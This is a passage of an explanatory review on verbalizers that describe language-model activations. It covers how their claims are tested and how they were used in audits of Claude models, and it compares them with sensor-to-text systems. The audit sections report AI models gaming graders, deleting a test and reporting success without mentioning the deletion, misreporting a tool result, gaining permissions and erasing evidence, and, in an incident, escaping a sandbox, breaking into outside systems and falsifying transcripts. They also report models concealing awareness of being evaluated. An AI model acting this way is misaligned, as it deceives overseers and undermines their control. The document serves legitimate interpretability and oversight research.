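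The edit may also have added something that wasn't in the original activation. A direction from "reward" to "penalty" might affect Claude's answer even if that activation contained no information about rewards. A useful control would add the same direction to activations whose descriptions don't mention a reward, and compare the effects. If it worked equally well there, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can produce a useful direction, but it would not support the original description.

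A successful edit supports at most the words that changed, because the software subtracts one reconstruction from the other, and whatever the original and edited descriptions share should largely cancel. The description that mentioned "rabbit" also contained the false quotation about a white jacket, and changing the rhyme did not test that quotation.

Šekrst and Geld propose using this kind of intervention to routinely check claims about what an activation does. An auditor would edit the claim and rebuild the activation from it. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts. In the Kyle case, this could mean changing "constructed scenario" to "real situation" and checking whether Claude became more likely to attempt blackmail.

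Testing a claim by intervening on the model would take much more computation than reading the description, but auditors could test only the few claims that affect a decision. The test only works for claims that predict a change in behaviour. If the predicted change doesn't occur, the claim may still be true because, for example, the edited direction may be inaccurate or the relevant computation may happen elsewhere in the model.

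Šekrst and Geld also want NLA reports to separate the text that identifies an activation from the text that explains its role, and to mark untested explanations as hypotheses. This wouldn't make the explanations more accurate, but readers would be less likely to treat a good reconstruction score as support for all of them.

### Training the target model to be easier to check

A linear probe is a more direct check because it reads the activation itself and doesn't depend on the description's wording. For example, an overseer could use a probe to measure whether the activation contains information about a forest, then compare the result with the verbalizer's claim that Mia is at a market. But the probe can't help if the relevant information is absent from the activation or hard to read.

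Dingeto therefore changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, chooses certain facts in advance and adds small linear classifiers that must predict them from the activations. During training, the target model is rewarded both for predicting the next token and for making these facts easy to read:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

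A larger $w$ puts more weight on readability. The target model and these classifiers could adapt to each other, so Dingeto discards the classifiers afterwards and tests the model with newly trained probes.

In the artificial stories, new probes could read all the chosen facts. New verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the hidden codes disappeared. The verbalizers still made false claims about the activity and ending, which the story hadn't reached, but changing these claims barely affected the reconstruction.

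Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen facts were whether any of 64 particular words had appeared in the recent text. The table gives the probes' AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
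| AUC for detecting the chosen words | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Words in a new verbalizer's descriptions that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| AUC for separating true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same when an adversary picks the false word that best preserves the reconstruction score | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The probes improved much more reliably than the descriptions. More than half of the verbalizer's stated words were still false, even though the activation contained the information. A stronger verbalizer and reconstructor raised the share of true words to 57%. Larger models, a direct reward for truth and several other changes didn't close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe.

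The adversary in the last row tries every available word and replaces a true word in the description with the false one that keeps the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word causes. The adversary can't edit the activation, so a probe reading the RECAP model's activations could still catch most of the false words. Probes on the ordinary model couldn't, because the information wasn't readable enough in its activations.

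With 64 words, the extra training raised the model's prediction error by 0.010 nats per token, which is too small to distinguish from no change. It is equivalent to a fall of about 1%, on average, in the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With 512 words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token, equivalent to a fall of about 13% to 18%. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, so developers would have to keep applying the method. Applying it at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit.

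The more serious limitation is that someone must choose the facts beforehand. For words outside the chosen set, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary model, so the method doesn't help check the unexpected claims that make open descriptions attractive.

The method is also untested on large models and on anything like an intention, which has no exact training label. Even a fact that the probe reads correctly may not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activation directly, the behaviour barely changed, so the model seems to have stored the chosen facts without using them much.

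### Comparing several methods

When no single test is decisive, researchers can check whether different methods support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and the active features of sparse autoencoders. This comparison is hard to make precise because descriptions are often more specific than feature labels. For example, a Korean history feature would fit a description of the Joseon royal annals whether or not the text mentioned the annals.

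*Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* compares two verbalizers. The experiment used a learned linear map to convert 45 feature directions from an SAE for Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-3-27B's activation format. Gemma's verbalizer described the converted directions much as Qwen's verbalizer described the originals, and the match was much closer than with random directions. So something in the descriptions stays the same when both the model and the verbalizer change. But both verbalizers were trained with the same method, so they could make the same mistakes.

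Attribution graphs provide more independent evidence. They estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output, so they can support or contradict a claim about why the model gave an answer. In one audit, descriptions suggested that Claude had ignored a tool's result in favour of an answer it had already worked out. An attribution graph, which could have contradicted the descriptions, showed that the earlier answer had the stronger influence. Attribution graphs are still approximations, though, and Šekrst and Geld note that some come from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, whose internal steps may differ from the original's.

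A result is weaker evidence for one explanation when other explanations predict it too. Descriptions mention testing more often when a prompt looks like a test, which fits the claim that Claude suspects it is being tested. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. To support the claim that Claude suspects a test, researchers would need cases where the explanations' predictions differ, such as a natural-sounding prompt that Claude has good reason to think is a test.

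## What have the descriptions found in audits of real models?

At Anthropic, descriptions have supplied some of the claims that auditors can test by intervening on a model. The company used these descriptions to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 and then Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists "activation oracles" among the tools. These were early verbalizers trained without known answers. The company later renamed them to avoid confusion with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues train on questions.

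### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian at points in the prompt before that word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian.

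The team then took five transcripts, in each of which Claude switched to a different language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. References to the new language appeared well before Claude wrote in it. The descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker and really spoke that language.

This suggested that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught Claude to look for faint clues to a user's "real" language. The team later found training data with this fault.

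That discovery strongly supports the explanation of the behaviour because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation. It gives less support to the wording of any one description. It's unclear how much the descriptions sped up the investigation, because the team didn't compare it with an investigation that used only transcripts. A Russian answer to an English prompt might have suggested mismatched data even without the descriptions.

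NLAs also helped the team investigate what it calls answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 would repeatedly give a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, although its written calculations kept arriving at 24. The team already suspected that Claude had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and the descriptions helped to check this.

### A tool result that Claude ignored

In another test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. Claude had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

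The transcript alone doesn't show whether Claude set out to mislead the user about what the tool returned or simply trusted its own arithmetic. According to the descriptions, Claude had worked out 491 before the tool ran and later went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

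The attribution graph supports the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and this earlier answer influenced the final answer more than the tool's 492 did, though both contributed. But the graph doesn't test whether Claude planned to deceive. The conclusion that it didn't is based on descriptions at earlier tokens not mentioning deception, which is weaker evidence because descriptions omit so much.

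### Reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model had to work without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" and set it to "True". One description of these tokens called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and others included speculation about what the grader would check, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

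A careful reader of the transcript could have found the variable suspicious without any descriptions. The descriptions added an apparent motive, but there is little other evidence for it. Anthropic didn't test whether the model's reasoning about a grader affected what it wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something similar in Opus 4.6, using the odd-number task where editing "reward" to "penalty" changed Claude's choice. But that is a different model in an artificial setting, and the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Claude gives an even number, and the team found that the behaviour apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

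In a second case, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, and these included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

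In this case, the instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the idea of grading was already in the text, although the model never wrote about it. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to learn one, and trusts the descriptions because so many of them agree. Trusting them for that reason is reasonable, but the same verbalizer wrote them all and could have made the same mistake each time.

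*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* recounts a more serious incident, in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it didn't have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

Descriptions can also point to a more innocent explanation than SAE features suggest. In one session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan. But the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate, and one included the words "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic interprets this to mean that the features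 tracked the model getting around a check, but that the model didn't regard this as wrong.

This example shows that sentences can express things a list of concepts can't. But the verbalizer could easily have supplied the excuse itself, since it is a version of the same model and would probably treat the same justification as plausible.

### How often does Claude suspect a test?

Developers usually measure awareness of being tested by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about it. A model can make fewer such remarks without suspecting tests any less often. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus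 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so, in seven evaluations of its alignment and nine of its capabilities. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, where the descriptions undercounted its awareness.

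Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated awareness in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

The team also flagged two of 50 transcripts from employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the text itself mentioned evaluations. The team treats this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 26% on an evaluation is well above that range, but a rate just over 5% is hard to distinguish from noise.

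The rule for flagging a transcript also magnifies rare errors. Suppose that one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, and that these errors are independent. The share of transcripts with at least one error among 50 descriptions would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. With 200 descriptions per transcript it would be 18%, although nothing about the model had changed. The figures are therefore relative, and comparing two of them makes sense only if both come from the same number of descriptions.

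Another problem is deciding what counts as awareness. The grader accepted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar format without concluding that someone is testing it. The verbalizer can also name well-known benchmarks, so the link to SWE-bench may have come from the verbalizer rather than the model.

### Changing the suspicion

To check these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change Claude's suspicion and looked at whether the descriptions changed too. They recorded Claude's activations on two matching prompts, only one of which included a statement that Claude was being tested. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction at each layer. They scaled these directions to a tenth of the typical length of an activation at the middle layer, then added them to Claude's activations or subtracted them.

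On all six evaluations in this test, adding the directions raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting them lowered it. This was true even of MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which Claude never mentioned a test. The team also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from the original Opus 4.6 audit. On six of them there was almost no awareness to suppress, and on the other three it fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

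These results show that the verbalizer responds to the idea of being tested, but not that it measures whether the model believes it is being tested. The researchers changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer was reporting an idea they had put into the activation.

In the other test, the team had Claude rewrite the user's messages in eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

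This avoids inserting anything into the activations, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because rewriting the question also removes the exam format.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated descriptions only at the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming response. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of turns, mostly unstated, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In 465 transcripts of internal Claude Code use, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed unstated awareness. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes real situations, which look more like its audits.

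Some audit examples seem to have little to do with AI safety. In one, a simulated credit union customer asked about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model responded with concern and gave crisis line details. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as real throughout, but one description referred to the exchange as "an AI safety test scenario".

Anthropic compared the descriptions with a linear probe for awareness of being tested. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the judgements based on descriptions. Both methods flagged the four examples that Anthropic presents in detail, so these examples make the methods seem to agree more than they did overall.

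Even a correct measurement wouldn't show whether the suspicion of being tested makes Claude behave better. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to testing in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Descriptions may not help much in predicting such effects. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

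### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the known answers that these studies lack by building a model organism, a model trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test methods for detecting it. Their model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, writes a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation but avoids discussing the evaluation in its reasoning.

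The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, it learned from about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models use the sign this way. It began to use the sign, but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. In the second stage, the researchers had another model edit those remarks out of the reasoning, then trained the original model to prefer the edited versions.

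When its instructions identified it as an X100 model, the model wrote the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. Stating that it was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. So the sign depends on what the model is told about evaluation, not only on the format of the question.

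The researchers then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tried ten linear probes and 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and they asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built all of these on the ordinary Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each method at the token just before the model starts reasoning.

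| Source of the prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' prompts) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the methods is reliable, and even these figures overstate their performance, because the researchers picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. The BBH scores mean very little, because BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. Much of the oracle's score also comes from something other than its training. With the training switched off, the best way of scoring the model's answers still gave a median of 0.58. Reading activations from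 later in the reasoning generally didn't help.

Donnelly and colleagues found that an oracle and several simpler methods can fail even in what they consider an easy setting, where obvious cues trigger the recognition. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they didn't test an NLA. An NLA might do better because it doesn't have to answer a leading question, but that would need to be tested.

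The model organism also differs from the cases that worry Anthropic most. It reacts mainly to questions that look like exams, and much less to requests that seem designed to provoke bad behaviour. On scenarios about AI agents that turn against their employers, it wrote the sign only 0.4% of the time, even when told it was being evaluated. A method that passed this test could still miss Claude's suspicion about Kyle.

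### Finding a hidden motive

Researchers can also know the right answer in advance by training a secret into a model and having an auditor look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such an audit on the model whose hidden motive was to please reward models, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

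The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it didn't know about the earlier research on the audited model. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, use an NLA, use an SAE, or search the training data. It had to explain why the model behaved oddly and list as many of the odd behaviours as it could. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final report, which counted as a success only if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models, and not if it just identified a habit such as the one involving chocolate.

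Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, used the NLA to describe the activations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases" in the descriptions.

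The results with training data depended on which data the auditor could search:

| Training data available | What helped |
|---|---|
| None | The NLA helped, the SAE did not |
| Only the early data, which contained the invented study | Searching worked well by itself, and the NLA added nothing |
| All of it | The NLA helped, the SAE did not |

Auditors did better with only the early training data than with all of it. When they had all of it, they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training and searched there first. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

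The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect an odd behaviour to a motive. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

Several features of the experiment helped the NLA. The team trained it on a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed an existing grading rubric, adding a clause that credits evidence from the model's internals. The change seems fair, because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but it favors the NLA, which produces that kind of evidence. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, so their agreement with the grader isn't an independent check of it.

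A 12% success rate also means that most audits failed. If the runs were independent, ten audits at that rate would have about a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 26% at a 3% rate. But an auditor of a real model would then have ten reports with different explanations and no known answer to check them against.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can describe the difference between their activations on the same prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracle. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave such differences to NLAs for four open models, each with 20 fine-tuned Taboo versions. They used neutral prompts that didn't mention the secret word or ask for it, and the descriptions named it for most of the Taboo models.

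The most informative tokens were generally in the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's message. An auditor could therefore look for the secret word before the model had received a question. Activations depend only on earlier text, so the difference at these tokens is the same whatever the user asks, and varying the prompt provides no new evidence there. As a result, the descriptions named the word almost every time for some models and almost never for others.

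The researchers also checked how often descriptions of one Taboo model mentioned the secret words of the others. Most of these words rarely appeared, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up for all of the models. An auditor would need the same kind of comparison to avoid mistaking something the verbalizer tends to produce for any model for a finding about the one being audited.

NLAs normally train on whole activations, so a difference between activations is an unfamiliar input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further on differences, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On seven Taboo models held out of training, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of descriptions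 with the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Secret words are easy to score, but harmful tendencies are closer to what an auditor would look for, so the researchers also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. An agent read the output of one method and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done. Scores range from 1 to 5 and are averaged over five attempts at each model.

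| What the agent had | Financial | Medical | Sports | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each model, no internals | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens, which combines several older readout methods and needs no training, did best on average. The format of the NLA's descriptions seems to have hurt its results. The descriptions typically opened with the genre of the text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent mistook the repeated remarks about genre for the main finding. The emphasis on genre comes from the texts that the verbalizer first learned from, and the result suggests that the agent's instructions or the description format could be improved. All three methods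 beat the agent that could only ask the model questions, but that agent was limited to five prompts, which is few for an auditor with access to the model.

### Audits, not live monitoring

In the published cases, researchers used descriptions to investigate selected transcripts, sometimes from a model still in training. Generating descriptions takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training.

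For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features for that task. Software regularly sampled transcripts from training and measured how active the features for chosen concepts were, such as deception or unsafe behaviour. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer for files that would show how its task was graded.

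Anthropic has continued to use NLAs on newer models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which has an Anthropic co-author, reports that NLAs are commonly used in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

Similar but less specific evidence exists for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic documented in June 2026. According to *claude fable 5*, an unofficial online version of their system card, analyses of Mythos 5's internals indicate that it knows its occasional reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports from the same card that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding tasks showed hidden awareness of being graded. In 6%,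 the model was exploiting the grader. Both accounts credit interpretability tools in general, so it's unclear how much of this evidence came from descriptions.

Outside investigators had no such descriptions to read when they studied a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) describes the investigation in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post based on the published reports. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board that the agents had used.

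The transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because the agents had researched how to alter them and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and according to Henry, OpenAI's report doesn't either. The investigators couldn't send new prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

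Henry develops probes for monitoring models, so he has an interest in concluding that someone should have examined the model's internals. His post also contains a reason to think simpler measures would have been enough. OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running at the time.

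Descriptions would have required much more preparation than that. Investigators who still have the model can recompute activations by running a stored transcript through it again, but they would also need a verbalizer trained to read them. For the falsified passages, the recomputed activations would reflect the altered text, not what the agent originally processed. To avoid this, OpenAI would have had to save activations, or descriptions of them, while the agents were running.

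## What changes when the signals come from sensors?

People can usually observe what sensors measure, so researchers can count the errors and omissions in descriptions of sensor readings. For example, someone who reads that a robot dropped a cup can look for it on the floor. Descriptions of a model's internal signals are harder to check, because an auditor who reads that Claude suspected it was being tested has nothing outside the model to compare the claim with.

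Otherwise the problem is much the same. A watch or a car produces far more numbers than a person can read, so software turns them into sentences, and an overseer acts on the sentences.

### From readings to a sentence

Some systems detect events with separate pieces of software and then write them up. Others learn the whole conversion from recordings paired with captions. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, took the first approach to explain why robots fail at household tasks. Their robot has a camera that also measures depth, a microphone, and a record of its gripper's state. The system works in four steps:

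1. It cuts the sound into clips by removing everything below a set volume, and treats each camera frame as a separate moment.
2. Detectors label the contents. They find the objects in each frame, their states (such as open or closed) and how they relate in space, using eight relations such as "inside" and "on top of". Each sound clip gets the best-matching label from a fixed list.
3. The system keeps a frame only if the objects or relations have changed, a sound has started or stopped, or the robot has finished a subgoal. It ignores objects that have nothing to do with the task.
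4. A template turns the remaining frames into text. GPT-4 checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal, and if it finds a failure, it explains the cause from the events up to that point.

In one case, GPT-4 concluded that the robot couldn't put a pot on the stove at 00:44 because it had dropped the pot at 00:36.

Suppose that a similar robot, with an added force sensor, tries to lift a cup. The gripper closes, the force sensor registers a small peak, the microphone picks up nothing, and the camera places the cup 3 millimetres from where it was before. The software ignores movements under 10 millimetres, so it records the cup as stationary. The subgoal was to lift the cup, so both events matter, and the system writes "the gripper closed but the cup did not move". Here is what that sentence drops:

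| Dropped | In the readings | How it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The arm began to lift 0.1 seconds before the gripper closed | It suggests that the robot lifted too early |
| Magnitude | The force peaked at 0.3 newtons | It suggests that the gripper missed the cup; 20 newtons would suggest a firm grip on a stuck cup |
| Noise | The camera's error is about 5 millimetres | The cup may have shifted slightly or not at all |
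| Confidence | The detector gave "cup" a probability of 70% | The object may not be a cup |

The sentence is true, but it would also be true if the cup were glued to the table. A graph of the readings would keep much of the detail that the sentence leaves out, so the intensive care trials that compared text with graphs are relevant here.

### Robots that explain their failures

Liu and colleagues tested their system on 100 failures they had deliberately caused in simulated homes, so they knew what had gone wrong each time. Some were execution failures, such as dropping an object, and others were planning failures, such as putting a pot on one burner and turning on another. Human evaluators judged the explanations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 identified the cause and the time of the failure.

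| What GPT-4 worked from | Execution: cause | Execution: time | Planning: cause | Planning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full system | 88.4 | 96.0 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| Only the end of each subgoal | 76.7 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Its own summary of all the detections | 55.8 | 67.4 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| The events, without checking subgoals first | 46.5 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 70.2 |

The third row starts from the same detections as the first, so its extra errors come from how GPT-4 selected and summarized them.

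These scores leave out a major source of error, because the simulator supplied the correct objects and states. On 30 failures with a real robot arm, the scores were slightly lower because the detectors made mistakes. Removing the sound reduced accuracy on execution failures by around 20%. A standard image-captioning model did worst. It described one scene as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", which was accurate but left out the open fridge and the apple in another bowl.

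A later system called RONAR, from *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), also selects key events, and builds up its narration as the task proceeds. The researchers measured how often its explanations matched the true cause of a failure and compared it with REFLECT, but they had to leave out REFLECT's sound component because their robot had no microphone. Sound had contributed so much in REFLECT's original tests that this comparison probably underrates it.

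### Learning from recordings and captions

A pipeline can report only the events and relations that its designers listed. A trained model could pick up others, but it needs many recordings with captions, and people rarely caption sensor data such as heart rate. *Sensor2Text* (2024) joins an encoder, which compresses wearable-sensor readings into a vector, to a language model that writes text from the vector. It makes up for the shortage of data by transferring knowledge from models trained on images and text.

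Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025), in *SensorLM*, had software write the captions instead. They collected nearly 60 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches. Each example covers one day, with 26 features (such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature) for each of its 1,440 minutes. The software writes three kinds of caption:

- Statistical captions give each feature's average, highest and lowest values, and how much it varied.
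- Structural captions describe trends, spikes and drops.
- Semantic captions name activities, sleep periods and moods that the wearer logged, with times, as in "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561".

SensorLM learns to write a day's caption from its readings and to match each day's readings with the right caption. For the matching task, let $s_i$ be a vector for one day's readings and $v_i$ a vector for its caption. The model minimizes

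$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other captions in the batch. This loss is small when the right caption is much more similar to the readings than the others are. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A matching term also trains the model to find the right readings for a caption.

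SensorLM picked the right caption out of 5,000 for 98.2% of days. But when it had to recognize which of 20 activities someone was doing, its average accuracy across the activities was only 31%, compared with 5% for guessing. The two tests used different data, but another likely reason for the gap is that the captions include times, which could be enough to find the right caption even if the model often confuses one activity with another. Similarly, NLA descriptions can identify an activation while getting the details wrong.

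General-purpose language models did no better than chance at the activity test when they received the readings as a table. A full day of readings takes more than 200,000 tokens, so raw numbers are a poor input for these models as well as people. SensorLM also wrote better captions than these models on 200 test recordings, though one of its published examples gets part of the day wrong.

The choice of captions affected what the model learned. With structural and semantic captions, it had an AUC of 0.84 for recognizing activities. Adding statistical captions lowered this to 0.66, but raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.68 for predicting whether someone had reported anxiety. A day's average heart rate may reflect a person's health, but it does little to help identify a bicycle ride. The best caption depends on the question, and the same is true of descriptions of activations.

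### Counting errors and omissions

When researchers know what happened, they can score a description in two ways:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant events mentioned}}{\text{all relevant events}}$$

Suppose ten relevant events occurred and a description makes five claims, four of which correctly report different events. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. For NLAs, researchers have estimated only precision, and only for claims about the input text. They can't calculate recall because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains.

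Sensor data, like activations, doesn't always come with a reliable record of what it represents. SensorLM's captions are only as accurate as the activity and sleep records behind them. Researchers can improve those records, for example by filming volunteers while they exercise, but they can't film what an activation represents.

### Do driving models act on what they write?

A description can be accurate about the road and still be wrong about why a car braked. This matters for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write out reasoning such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then plan a path. The same model writes the reasoning and plans the path, so the text is closer to a chain of thought than to a verbalizer's description. But we can still ask whether the stated reason caused the planned path, and the path is easy to measure.

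Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They kept the images the same, changed the model's written reasoning, and measured how far the planned path moved on average. A model may react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. If $d_T$ is the distance the path moves after edit $T$, the effect of the edit is

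$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

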